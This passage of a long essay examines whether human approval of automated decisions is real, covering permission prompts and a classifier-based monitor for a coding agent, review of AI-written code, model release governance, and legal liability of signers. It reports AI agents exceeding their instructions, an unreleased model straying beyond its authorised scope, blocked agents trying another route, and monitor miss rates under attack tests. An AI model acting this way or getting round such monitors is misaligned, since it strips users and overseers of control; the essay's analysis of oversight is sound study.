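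Some evidence suggests that reliable systems make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If so, an experiment with many machine errors would overstate how many a reviewer catches at work. Beck and colleagues found no such effect in 2025, when whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no real difference to how people judged the next seven. But people can't develop the same trust from three tables as from months of using a system that is nearly always right.

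Short sessions also leave out changes that come with long use. A doctor who relies on a program for years may lose some of the skill she needs to check it, and a caseworker who uses a program may learn which cases it gets wrong. Time pressure is also hard to reproduce. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, it makes people rely on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

In most of these experiments, a mistake cost the participant a few euros at most and harmed no patient or prisoner. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, but they could also make them more afraid to depart from a recommendation, since they may expect blame if they are wrong. People at work seem to intervene much less than people in the laboratory. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of estimates, whereas Catalan prison staff agree with RisCanvi's risk ratings 96.8% of the time, according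 to a figure cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. That paper notes that staff press one button to confirm the program's assessment or another to modify it, without recording a judgment of their own.

Experiments may also underestimate what reviewers can do, because participants usually see only the information the program used. The professionals in the European study thought their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation and personal qualities, which they couldn't do in the experiment. Doctors classifying recorded heartbeats couldn't examine the patient or check other vital signs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, however, gave participants evidence that contradicted the prediction and found no automation bias. A caseworker who has met the applicant is in a similar position, if she has time to compare what she learned with the score.

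## How do AI companies use human approval?

AI companies have programmers approve the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step on their own) and have executives approve the release of new models. A programmer usually knows enough to judge a single action, but she may have to judge hundreds a day. Executives make far fewer decisions, but they can't evaluate the model themselves.

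### What happens at a permission prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug. The agent chooses a first action, such as running a test, and the software checks it against a list of rules. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead. For others, the software pauses and shows her the command. She can approve it, reject it, or tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. If she approves it, the command runs. The agent then reads the result and chooses its next action.

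Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default settings, under which a programmer had to approve every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Unlike Polish job counsellors, who had to write a justification when they disagreed with their program, the programmer can refuse without writing one, but a refusal delays her own work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts asking them to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that people approve without looking, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they are willing to refuse. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different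 one, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic tested whether people notice. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

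| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. If they had checked everything it let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have read the commands less carefully than a programmer whose database was at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more code changes.

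Attention seems to fade during a session. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic found that 62% of users had already used a mode that skips permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

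An Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, found that users become more permissive with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stepped in before the agent did damage, such as deleting a database.

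Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to the classifier. This "auto mode" became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A judge who reads a police officer's affidavit lacks this protection, because the affidavit contains the officer's own explanations.

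In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones. About five in six of its refusals would therefore be mistaken. People would soon lose patience with a human reviewer who was wrong that often, but an agent blocked by the classifier usually tries another way.

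Evidence from everyday use also favours the classifier. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample included only flagged sessions, and another AI model graded them. Users also chose their own settings, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap.

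Relying on one classifier has its own risk, because an attacker who finds a command it overlooks could use that command against many users. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

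### Reviewing code written by AI

Approving commands is only one stage of review. When the agent has finished, the programmer normally submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and someone then merges it into the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

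| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 at the level of use reached by April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

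The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the changes in the table share a starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. So reviewers as a group did at least as much as before, but they couldn't keep up with the new code.

He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is an approval rate, so it reveals little about the quality of review. If the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient, the rate could stay the same. A pull request can also fail to merge because its author abandons it.

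Reverts, which undo merged changes, are more informative. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate therefore misses security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

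Even if quality did hold steady, the reason would be unclear. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught many.

Some evidence suggests that people still read AI-written code carefully. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

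AI companies have the same problem in their own research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that output had increased while human review comments per line of code had declined.

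Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises it, corrects it and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do this without understanding the result. She may then be close to a nominal approver, however many results she approves.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

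In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its user is supposed to check its work, but she also wants it to finish her task. She takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also gets out of practice because she no longer does the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

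AI companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could make the next version's output sound more confident and easier to skim. Users would then find it even harder to spot mistakes. This can happen even if no one at the company wants users to be careless.

Mitchell and colleagues offer no new data, and the support for their claims varies. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports the claim about fatigue. Fatigue is different from losing a skill, because a tired person may recover after a break.

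As evidence of lasting effects, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. But those developers were learning something new, and a programmer with twenty years' experience might lose much less. The effect of careless approvals on agents' training is still a hypothesis. To test it, a company would have to compare agents trained on careful approvals with agents trained on careless ones.

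Evidence from open-source software, where review records are public, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors responsible for little of the existing code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. This reverses the usual pattern and is worrying because these contributors probably know the code less well.

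*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring. In the median project, almost no pull requests were merged without review, whether people or agents had written them. The two findings may be compatible. This study calculated a rate for each project before combining the rates, so a few very busy projects that skip review would barely affect its result.

Among the projects that skipped reviews, maintainers (the people in charge of a project) merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. They seem to check the changes they consider riskier. The rates for human-written changes ranged from 8% to 14%, lower than even the rate for agents' bug fixes.

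People also merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), but pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. If people wrote those comments, the speed alone is weak evidence that reviewers were careless. People may merge agents' work faster because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case in which a maintainer reviewed malicious code and rejected it.

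Mitchell and colleagues are most convincing about long series of small approvals. Users who accept 97% of commands still reject 39% of plans, so working with an agent doesn't seem to make them unwilling to disagree. This difference also supports the view that design matters, because users can understand a plan and argue with it. Auto mode removes many of the small approvals, but it also gives users fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

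### Approving the release of a model

An executive who approves a new model can't find out whether it is safe by reading its code or trying it for an afternoon. Like the superior Aghion and Tirole describe, she waits for her subordinates' report, and much of what she knows comes from people who work for the company that wants to sell the model.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff test the model, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

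Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to go ahead. Before doing so, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a corporate governance body had to accept a written argument that a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability was safe enough before its general release. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the other companies may have changed theirs, so these details may be out of date.

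These arrangements give several people the formal authority to stop a release, but they don't all have independent information. OpenAI's advisory group can question the test results, but its members are employees too. A board that receives only those results and a recommendation will find it hard to disagree with either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes a similar point about the industry, where the companies that build the most powerful models also do much of the safety testing.

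Companies sometimes stop their own products. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This account does not establish who made the decision. If the chief executive followed his staff's advice, the case shows that bad test results can reach him and change a decision. It would be evidence that the board has real authority only if the directors had insisted on stopping a release he wanted. We can't infer from a single refusal how many models with similar problems a company has approved.

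### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment.
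- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The important change for directors is that they would hear from the auditor as well as from management. This adds information only if the auditor can find things that management missed or left out. An auditor who only reads the staff's test reports adds no more than the lay judge who copies the professional.

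The accord doesn't ensure that auditors will have the access they need. According to Business Standard, it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a lot of influence over how outsiders assess them. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have separately committed to embedding outside auditors with access to internal work. This could make it easier for an auditor to disagree with management based on her own evidence.

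The auditor also has a narrower task than the directors. She assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, while the directors have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The committee's listed duties don't include blocking a release, although directors who must ensure that the company fixes a problem could presumably insist on a delay.

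The companies signed the accord voluntarily, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its statement that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

A decision about public release can also come too late. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent serious incidents involved models that weren't yet public. The accord's controls also apply during training, so a board committee could hear about a problem before anyone asks it to approve a release. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no published system for checking AI companies that requires the responsible people to show they understand what they are building before development continues. An auditor could therefore find every control in order at a company where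 nobody could explain the code an agent had written for its next model.

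## Who answers for a decision that was signed but not examined?

The directors of an AI company who approve a model's release usually depend on tests they didn't run. Directors in older industries have long relied on other people's work in a similar way, and some have ended up in court over it. Judges in these cases consider both what the approver examined and what the law expected of her. Some laws protect a director who reasonably trusted an expert, while others require her to check for herself. A lawyer who signs a document can be answerable for its contents, and an executive can be answerable, because of her job, for information she failed to pass on.

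### When trusting an expert is a defence

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law governs their directors. Under section 141(e) of that law, directors "shall . . . be fully protected" when they reasonably rely in good faith on expert advice, as quoted in Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors are protected only if they rely on the advice in good faith and believe it falls within the expert's professional competence, and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

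A director can rely on advice she couldn't have produced herself, such as an investment bank's valuation of a company. The law in effect accepts Hardwig's case for deference and requires her to judge the expert instead of the question, much as Goldman says a layman can.

Uebler argues that the protection should also cover directors who have a personal interest in the decision. These directors need advice as much as anyone, but they also have a reason to hire an adviser who will tell them what they want to hear. A court would have to look closely at how they chose the adviser, because otherwise they could easily obtain the defence by paying for a favourable opinion.

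The defence failed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, who was close to retirement, ran Trans Union, a company that made most of its money by leasing railway cars. In September 1980 he proposed that the investor Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom hadn't worked out what the company was worth. He had only asked a colleague whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it within five years.

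Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it. The chief financial officer, who had learned of the deal that morning, told the board that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, but that his studies were not a valuation of the company. A lawyer warned the directors that they might be sued if they refused the offer. After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

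The five outside directors were four chief executives and a former business school dean, and nobody accused the board of dishonesty. A lower court had ruled in the board's favour, but a majority of the Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. It held that section 141(e) didn't protect them because nobody had given them a report worth relying on. Van Gorkom described a contract he had never seen, and the finance chief's figures concerned what a buyer could afford to borrow. The court required "good faith, not blind, reliance" and thought that reasonable questions would have exposed the problem. Hardwig's point that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence applies almost literally here.

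It is less clear that the shareholders lost money. They received about 45% more than the market price, and the holders of almost 70% of the shares voted for the deal. Trans Union's bank spent three months looking for a better offer without securing one, though the agreement with Pritzker made it harder for rivals to bid. The court objected to how the board had made its decision, and found that the board hadn't told shareholders everything they needed to know.

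In 1986 Delaware began letting companies adopt a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have one. Honest directors who repeated the Trans Union directors' mistake today might therefore owe no damages.

### Approving accounts is the directors' own job

Australian law leaves directors less room to rely on others when they approve the company's accounts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) concerned Centro, a group that owned and managed shopping centres. On 6 September 2007 its directors approved accounts that showed about A$1.5 billion of debt as non-current when it was current, meaning broadly that it fell due within a year. Accounts for a related Centro group misclassified about A$500 million of debt in the same way. The directors also approved accounts that left out guarantees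 of about US$1.75 billion.

The directors had followed accepted practice. They had an audit committee of non-executive directors, who don't work in management, plus accounting staff and an outside auditor, and all of them missed the error. An experienced auditor testified that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executives to notice a failure to comply with accounting policies.

Justice Middleton accepted that the directors were honest, intelligent and conscientious, but found that all seven had broken the law. The law required them to form their own opinion on whether the accounts were true and fair, so they had to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what they knew about the company. They couldn't rely solely on others, "no matter how competent or trustworthy they may appear to be".

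It mattered that Centro's directors knew about the debts, or should have known. They could have seen that the accounts were wrong without investigating, just by knowing what current liabilities are and noticing that Centro had more of them than the accounts showed.

A year earlier, a New Zealand court had cleared the directors of Feltex, a carpet maker, over a similar mistake with a bank loan. The judge found it unrealistic to expect directors to apply complex new accounting standards themselves when they had hired specialists to advise on them. Middleton agreed that directors needn't master the standards, but said that the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), wasn't asking for that. The distinction is fine, since in both cases the experts had put debt in the wrong category. It seems to depend on whether a director could have seen the mistake without expert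 knowledge.

Directors can't use their own ignorance as an excuse either. Middleton cites the earlier case *Gamble v Hoffman*, in which the court refused to lower the standard for a man who had left school at fourteen and spent his life growing fruit and vegetables. Unlike a lay judge, who can do her job without legal training, a company director has to know enough to read a balance sheet.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), Middleton imposed much lighter penalties than ASIC wanted. Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)* lists the results:

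| Defendant | What ASIC asked for | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-executive directors | A ban of 6 to 18 months and A$30,000 to A$60,000 each | A declaration that they broke the law, and a share of the costs |
| Chief executive | A three-year ban and A$100,000 | A$30,000 and a share of the costs |
| Chief financial officer | A three-year ban and A$100,000 | A two-year ban and no fine |

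Middleton thought the declarations and the damage to the non-executives' reputations were punishment enough and would also deter other directors. He gave the costs no weight because the defendants were insured, which suggests that insurers would pay much of the bill. Professional bodies can add their own sanctions. According to *Andrew T Scott*, a notice from the accountants' organisation CPA Australia, the organisation's disciplinary tribunal found in 2013 that Centro's chief executive had breached its rules. He denied the complaint.

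The court banned only the chief financial officer, who had apparently looked hardest. As best he could recall, he had gone through the balance sheet line by line, but he still missed the error. Getting the accounts right was one of his most important tasks, whereas the non-executives were supposed to supervise. The court punished people according to their responsibility for finding the error.

### Responsibility that comes with the job

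Fifteen years later, ASIC failed to hold another board liable. It had sued 11 current and former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment over their handling of risks such as money laundering. In March 2026, ASIC announced in *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* that the court had found against the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer but dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors. ASIC proved four of its seven claims against the chief executive and all three against the legal and risk officer (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*).

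*What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that the non-executive directors could rely on these two executives to tell them about serious risks, but neither did. The board papers contained some of the relevant facts, but sometimes only in an appendix or in a report that understated them. The directors had no warning that they should stop trusting management.

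The Centro directors had no such warning either, but they still lost, probably because they had to approve a particular document and already knew facts that contradicted it. ASIC's case against Star's directors, by contrast, depended on what they should have found out for themselves.

If a fact in an appendix doesn't count against a director who missed it, a director who skims the papers may be safer than one who reads the appendix and does nothing. Justice Lee still warned against using AI summaries as a substitute for reading and questioning board papers, according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*. He noted that directors now commonly use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and he saw "considerable potential" in this. But a summary could easily leave out the kind of detail that was in the appendices to Star's board papers.

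ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* reports that the court fined Star's chief executive A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It fined the legal chief A$400,000 and banned her for seven. Two other executives who had admitted breaches received fines of A$180,000 and A$60,000 and shorter bans.

The judge found that the legal chief knew alarming facts about an overseas junket, a business that brings gamblers to casinos, and failed to report them to the board. She was liable because of her role, whether or not she had signed anything. These fines are much larger than the one Centro's chief executive received, but Australia has raised its maximum penalties since then. The misconduct also differed, since she withheld what she knew, while Centro's executives overlooked a mistake.

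British financial regulation assigns this kind of responsibility in advance. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can take action against her if the bank breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

### What a signature promises

A lawyer who signs a document filed in an American federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a filing that cited court cases an AI tool had invented. One lawyer had drafted the filing, and the other two had let their signatures go on it without checking it. The judge punished the drafter more heavily than the other two.

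The two signers contributed less to the mistake than the author did, but they could have found it in minutes by looking up the cases. Unlike a Delaware director, a lawyer can't defend herself just by saying she trusted a competent colleague. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated checking as the signer's personal duty and held that a judge couldn't sanction the signer's firm instead. Since 1993 the rule has normally made the firm jointly responsible, so a partner who presses a junior lawyer to sign something unread puts the firm at risk too.

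In the American mortgage scandal known as "robo-signing", the people who signed the documents had less power than lawyers. To repossess a home through the courts, a lender typically had to file an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010 it emerged that mortgage company employees had been signing these affidavits in bulk. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Over 21 eight-hour days, that leaves about one minute for each, even if he did nothing else.

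The affidavits could be false even when the debt was real, because the signer swore to personal knowledge he didn't have. Many of the borrowers had missed payments, so a careful check would often have confirmed what the lender claimed. An audit that counted only wrong amounts would have missed the false claim of personal knowledge.

Prosecutors charged few of the ordinary signers. The president of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013, but her staff had forged signatures, which is worse than signing without reading. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of that was help for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. The settlement also covered other abuses, so we can't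 tell how much of it was for the false affidavits, but the banks clearly paid far more than the people who signed them.

### Proving that nobody looked

Homeowners' lawyers exposed robo-signing because they could question the signers under oath. In *Van Gorkom*, the shareholders' lawyers questioned eight of the ten directors within four weeks of filing the lawsuit. But people who challenge a decision by an American government department usually can't question the official who made it.

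In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself before setting maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents claimed that he had neither heard nor read it. The Court said that this, if true, would make his order invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". His subordinates could still collect and analyse the evidence for him.

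The dispute came back to the court several times. At one point the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that he should never have had to answer. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom the losing side can't question about how he reached his decision.

The Secretary therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected can't normally ask him whether he did. This restriction is reasonable, because almost every losing party would want to question the official, and officials who sign many orders would spend much of their time testifying. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) makes an exception when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. But to use it, a challenger needs evidence of misconduct before she can question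 the official, who is the person most likely to have that evidence.

Without testimony, it is hard to tell an approver who only signed from one who reviewed the decision carefully, because both leave a signature, a date and perhaps reasons that someone else drafted. A challenger may be able to show that the approver had no time to read, as with Cigna's batches of denials, or that the document arrived after the decision. But such evidence only works in extreme cases. If an official had a whole afternoon to read a file and didn't, the record may not show it.

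### Is the signer the wrong person to punish?

| Approver | What they knew | What they could have found out | Was checking their job? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans Union's directors | They had seen no valuation or contract | Van Gorkom hadn't read the contract either | Yes | Liable for damages |
| Centro's non-executives | About the debts, or should have | The accounts misclassified them | Yes, when approving the accounts | Declarations and costs |
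| Star's non-executives | What executives had told them | Some further facts in appendices | Mainly to supervise | Not liable |
| The *Wadsworth* co-signers | They hadn't checked the filing | The cases didn't exist | Yes | Sanctioned |
| Robo-signers | They lacked the knowledge they swore to | Very little in a minute | Only on paper | Few charged |

Courts seem to be harshest on people who knew about a problem and hid it, such as Star's legal chief. How they treat people who merely failed to look depends a lot on how easily those people could have discovered the mistake. The Chinese lay assessors are at the other extreme, because they share in a judgment but don't answer for it.

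A common objection to making signers liable is that it punishes the wrong person. The signer may be a junior employee following orders, while the manager who set her quota never signs anything. Critics raise the same objection when people who operate machines are blamed for the machines' errors. The objection is most serious under strict liability, where a signer is liable for every error however carefully she looked. None of the rules in these cases imposes strict liability. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and Middleton stressed that a mistake doesn't by itself prove negligence.

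An advantage of strict liability is that nobody needs to prove what the signer did. Suppose 10 documents in 1,000 contain an error, and careful reading would catch eight of them. Under strict liability, a signer pays ten fines if she reads nothing and two if she reads everything, so reading saves her eight fines. Now suppose the law fines her only for errors in documents she didn't read, and courts can prove this half the time. She then pays about five fines if she reads nothing and none if she reads everything, so reading saves her about five. Strict liability gives her a stronger reason to read, but it also fines a careful signer twice for errors she couldn't have caught.

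This argument assumes that she can choose to read. An employee with one minute per affidavit can't, so a fine would punish him for failing to refuse or resign. It makes more sense to fine the employer, who can hire more people or lower the quota. By contrast, Centro's directors and the *Wadsworth* lawyers could have asked for more time or refused to approve the document, and others trusted their approval partly because of their professional standing.

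Robo-signers were partly to blame, since they swore to something they knew was untrue. A small penalty for the signer could discourage false swearing, as long as the employer pays a much larger one. If only the signer pays, the employer can replace her and keep the quota.

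## When does human review count in law?

Organisations have a further legal reason to put a person's name on a program's decision. European and British law gives people extra rights only when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. A lender or an employer can therefore save time and avoid awkward questions by saying that its staff review every case. If the review is nominal, the person affected is worse off than if the organisation had admitted to automating the decision, because the law assumes she has already had the human review she could otherwise demand.

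### A ban that depends on the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment "without any human intervention".

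An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

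Read literally, "solely" in Article 22 would exclude any decision that an employee confirmed with a click, and the preamble's phrase "without any human intervention" supports that reading. This reading would be easy to apply, since an organisation would only have to check whether somebody clicked, but it would also make the article very easy to avoid.

The EU's data protection regulators, then working together as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected the literal reading of Article 22 in guidelines finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without any real influence on the result doesn't count. But the guidelines don't bind courts or specify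 how long a review should take or how often a genuine reviewer would disagree.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court considered the employees' role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had.

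Uber lost on this point because it couldn't show that its human review was real. The livestock agents who challenged the US Secretary of Agriculture were in a much weaker position because they weren't entitled to question him. European data protection law requires an organisation to show that it handles personal data lawfully, so a missing record of the review hurts the organisation more than the person complaining.

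### When the score is already the decision

Human review may also come too late to matter. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

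If that argument had succeeded, she couldn't have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain a decision it hadn't taken, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the Court interpreted broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scores were. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The calculation is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains.

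Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that whether a score could be a decision was the least clear of these steps, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score, and the outcome it depends on is hard to interpret. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. At one, an employee spends twenty minutes reading each file and usually agrees that the loan is too risky, while at the other an employee just clicks "refuse". The score seems equally decisive at both, although only the first bank examines the applications.

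The judgment regulates the company that produces the score, so the applicant would still have rights against SCHUFA even if the careful bank made a human decision of its own, as it may well have done. The judgment's implications are less clear when a single organisation calculates the score and acts on it, as in the Polish job centres. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved. A single organisation can't say that somebody else has the explanation, so the question is again whether its staff really decide.

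### The EU has not yet changed Article 22

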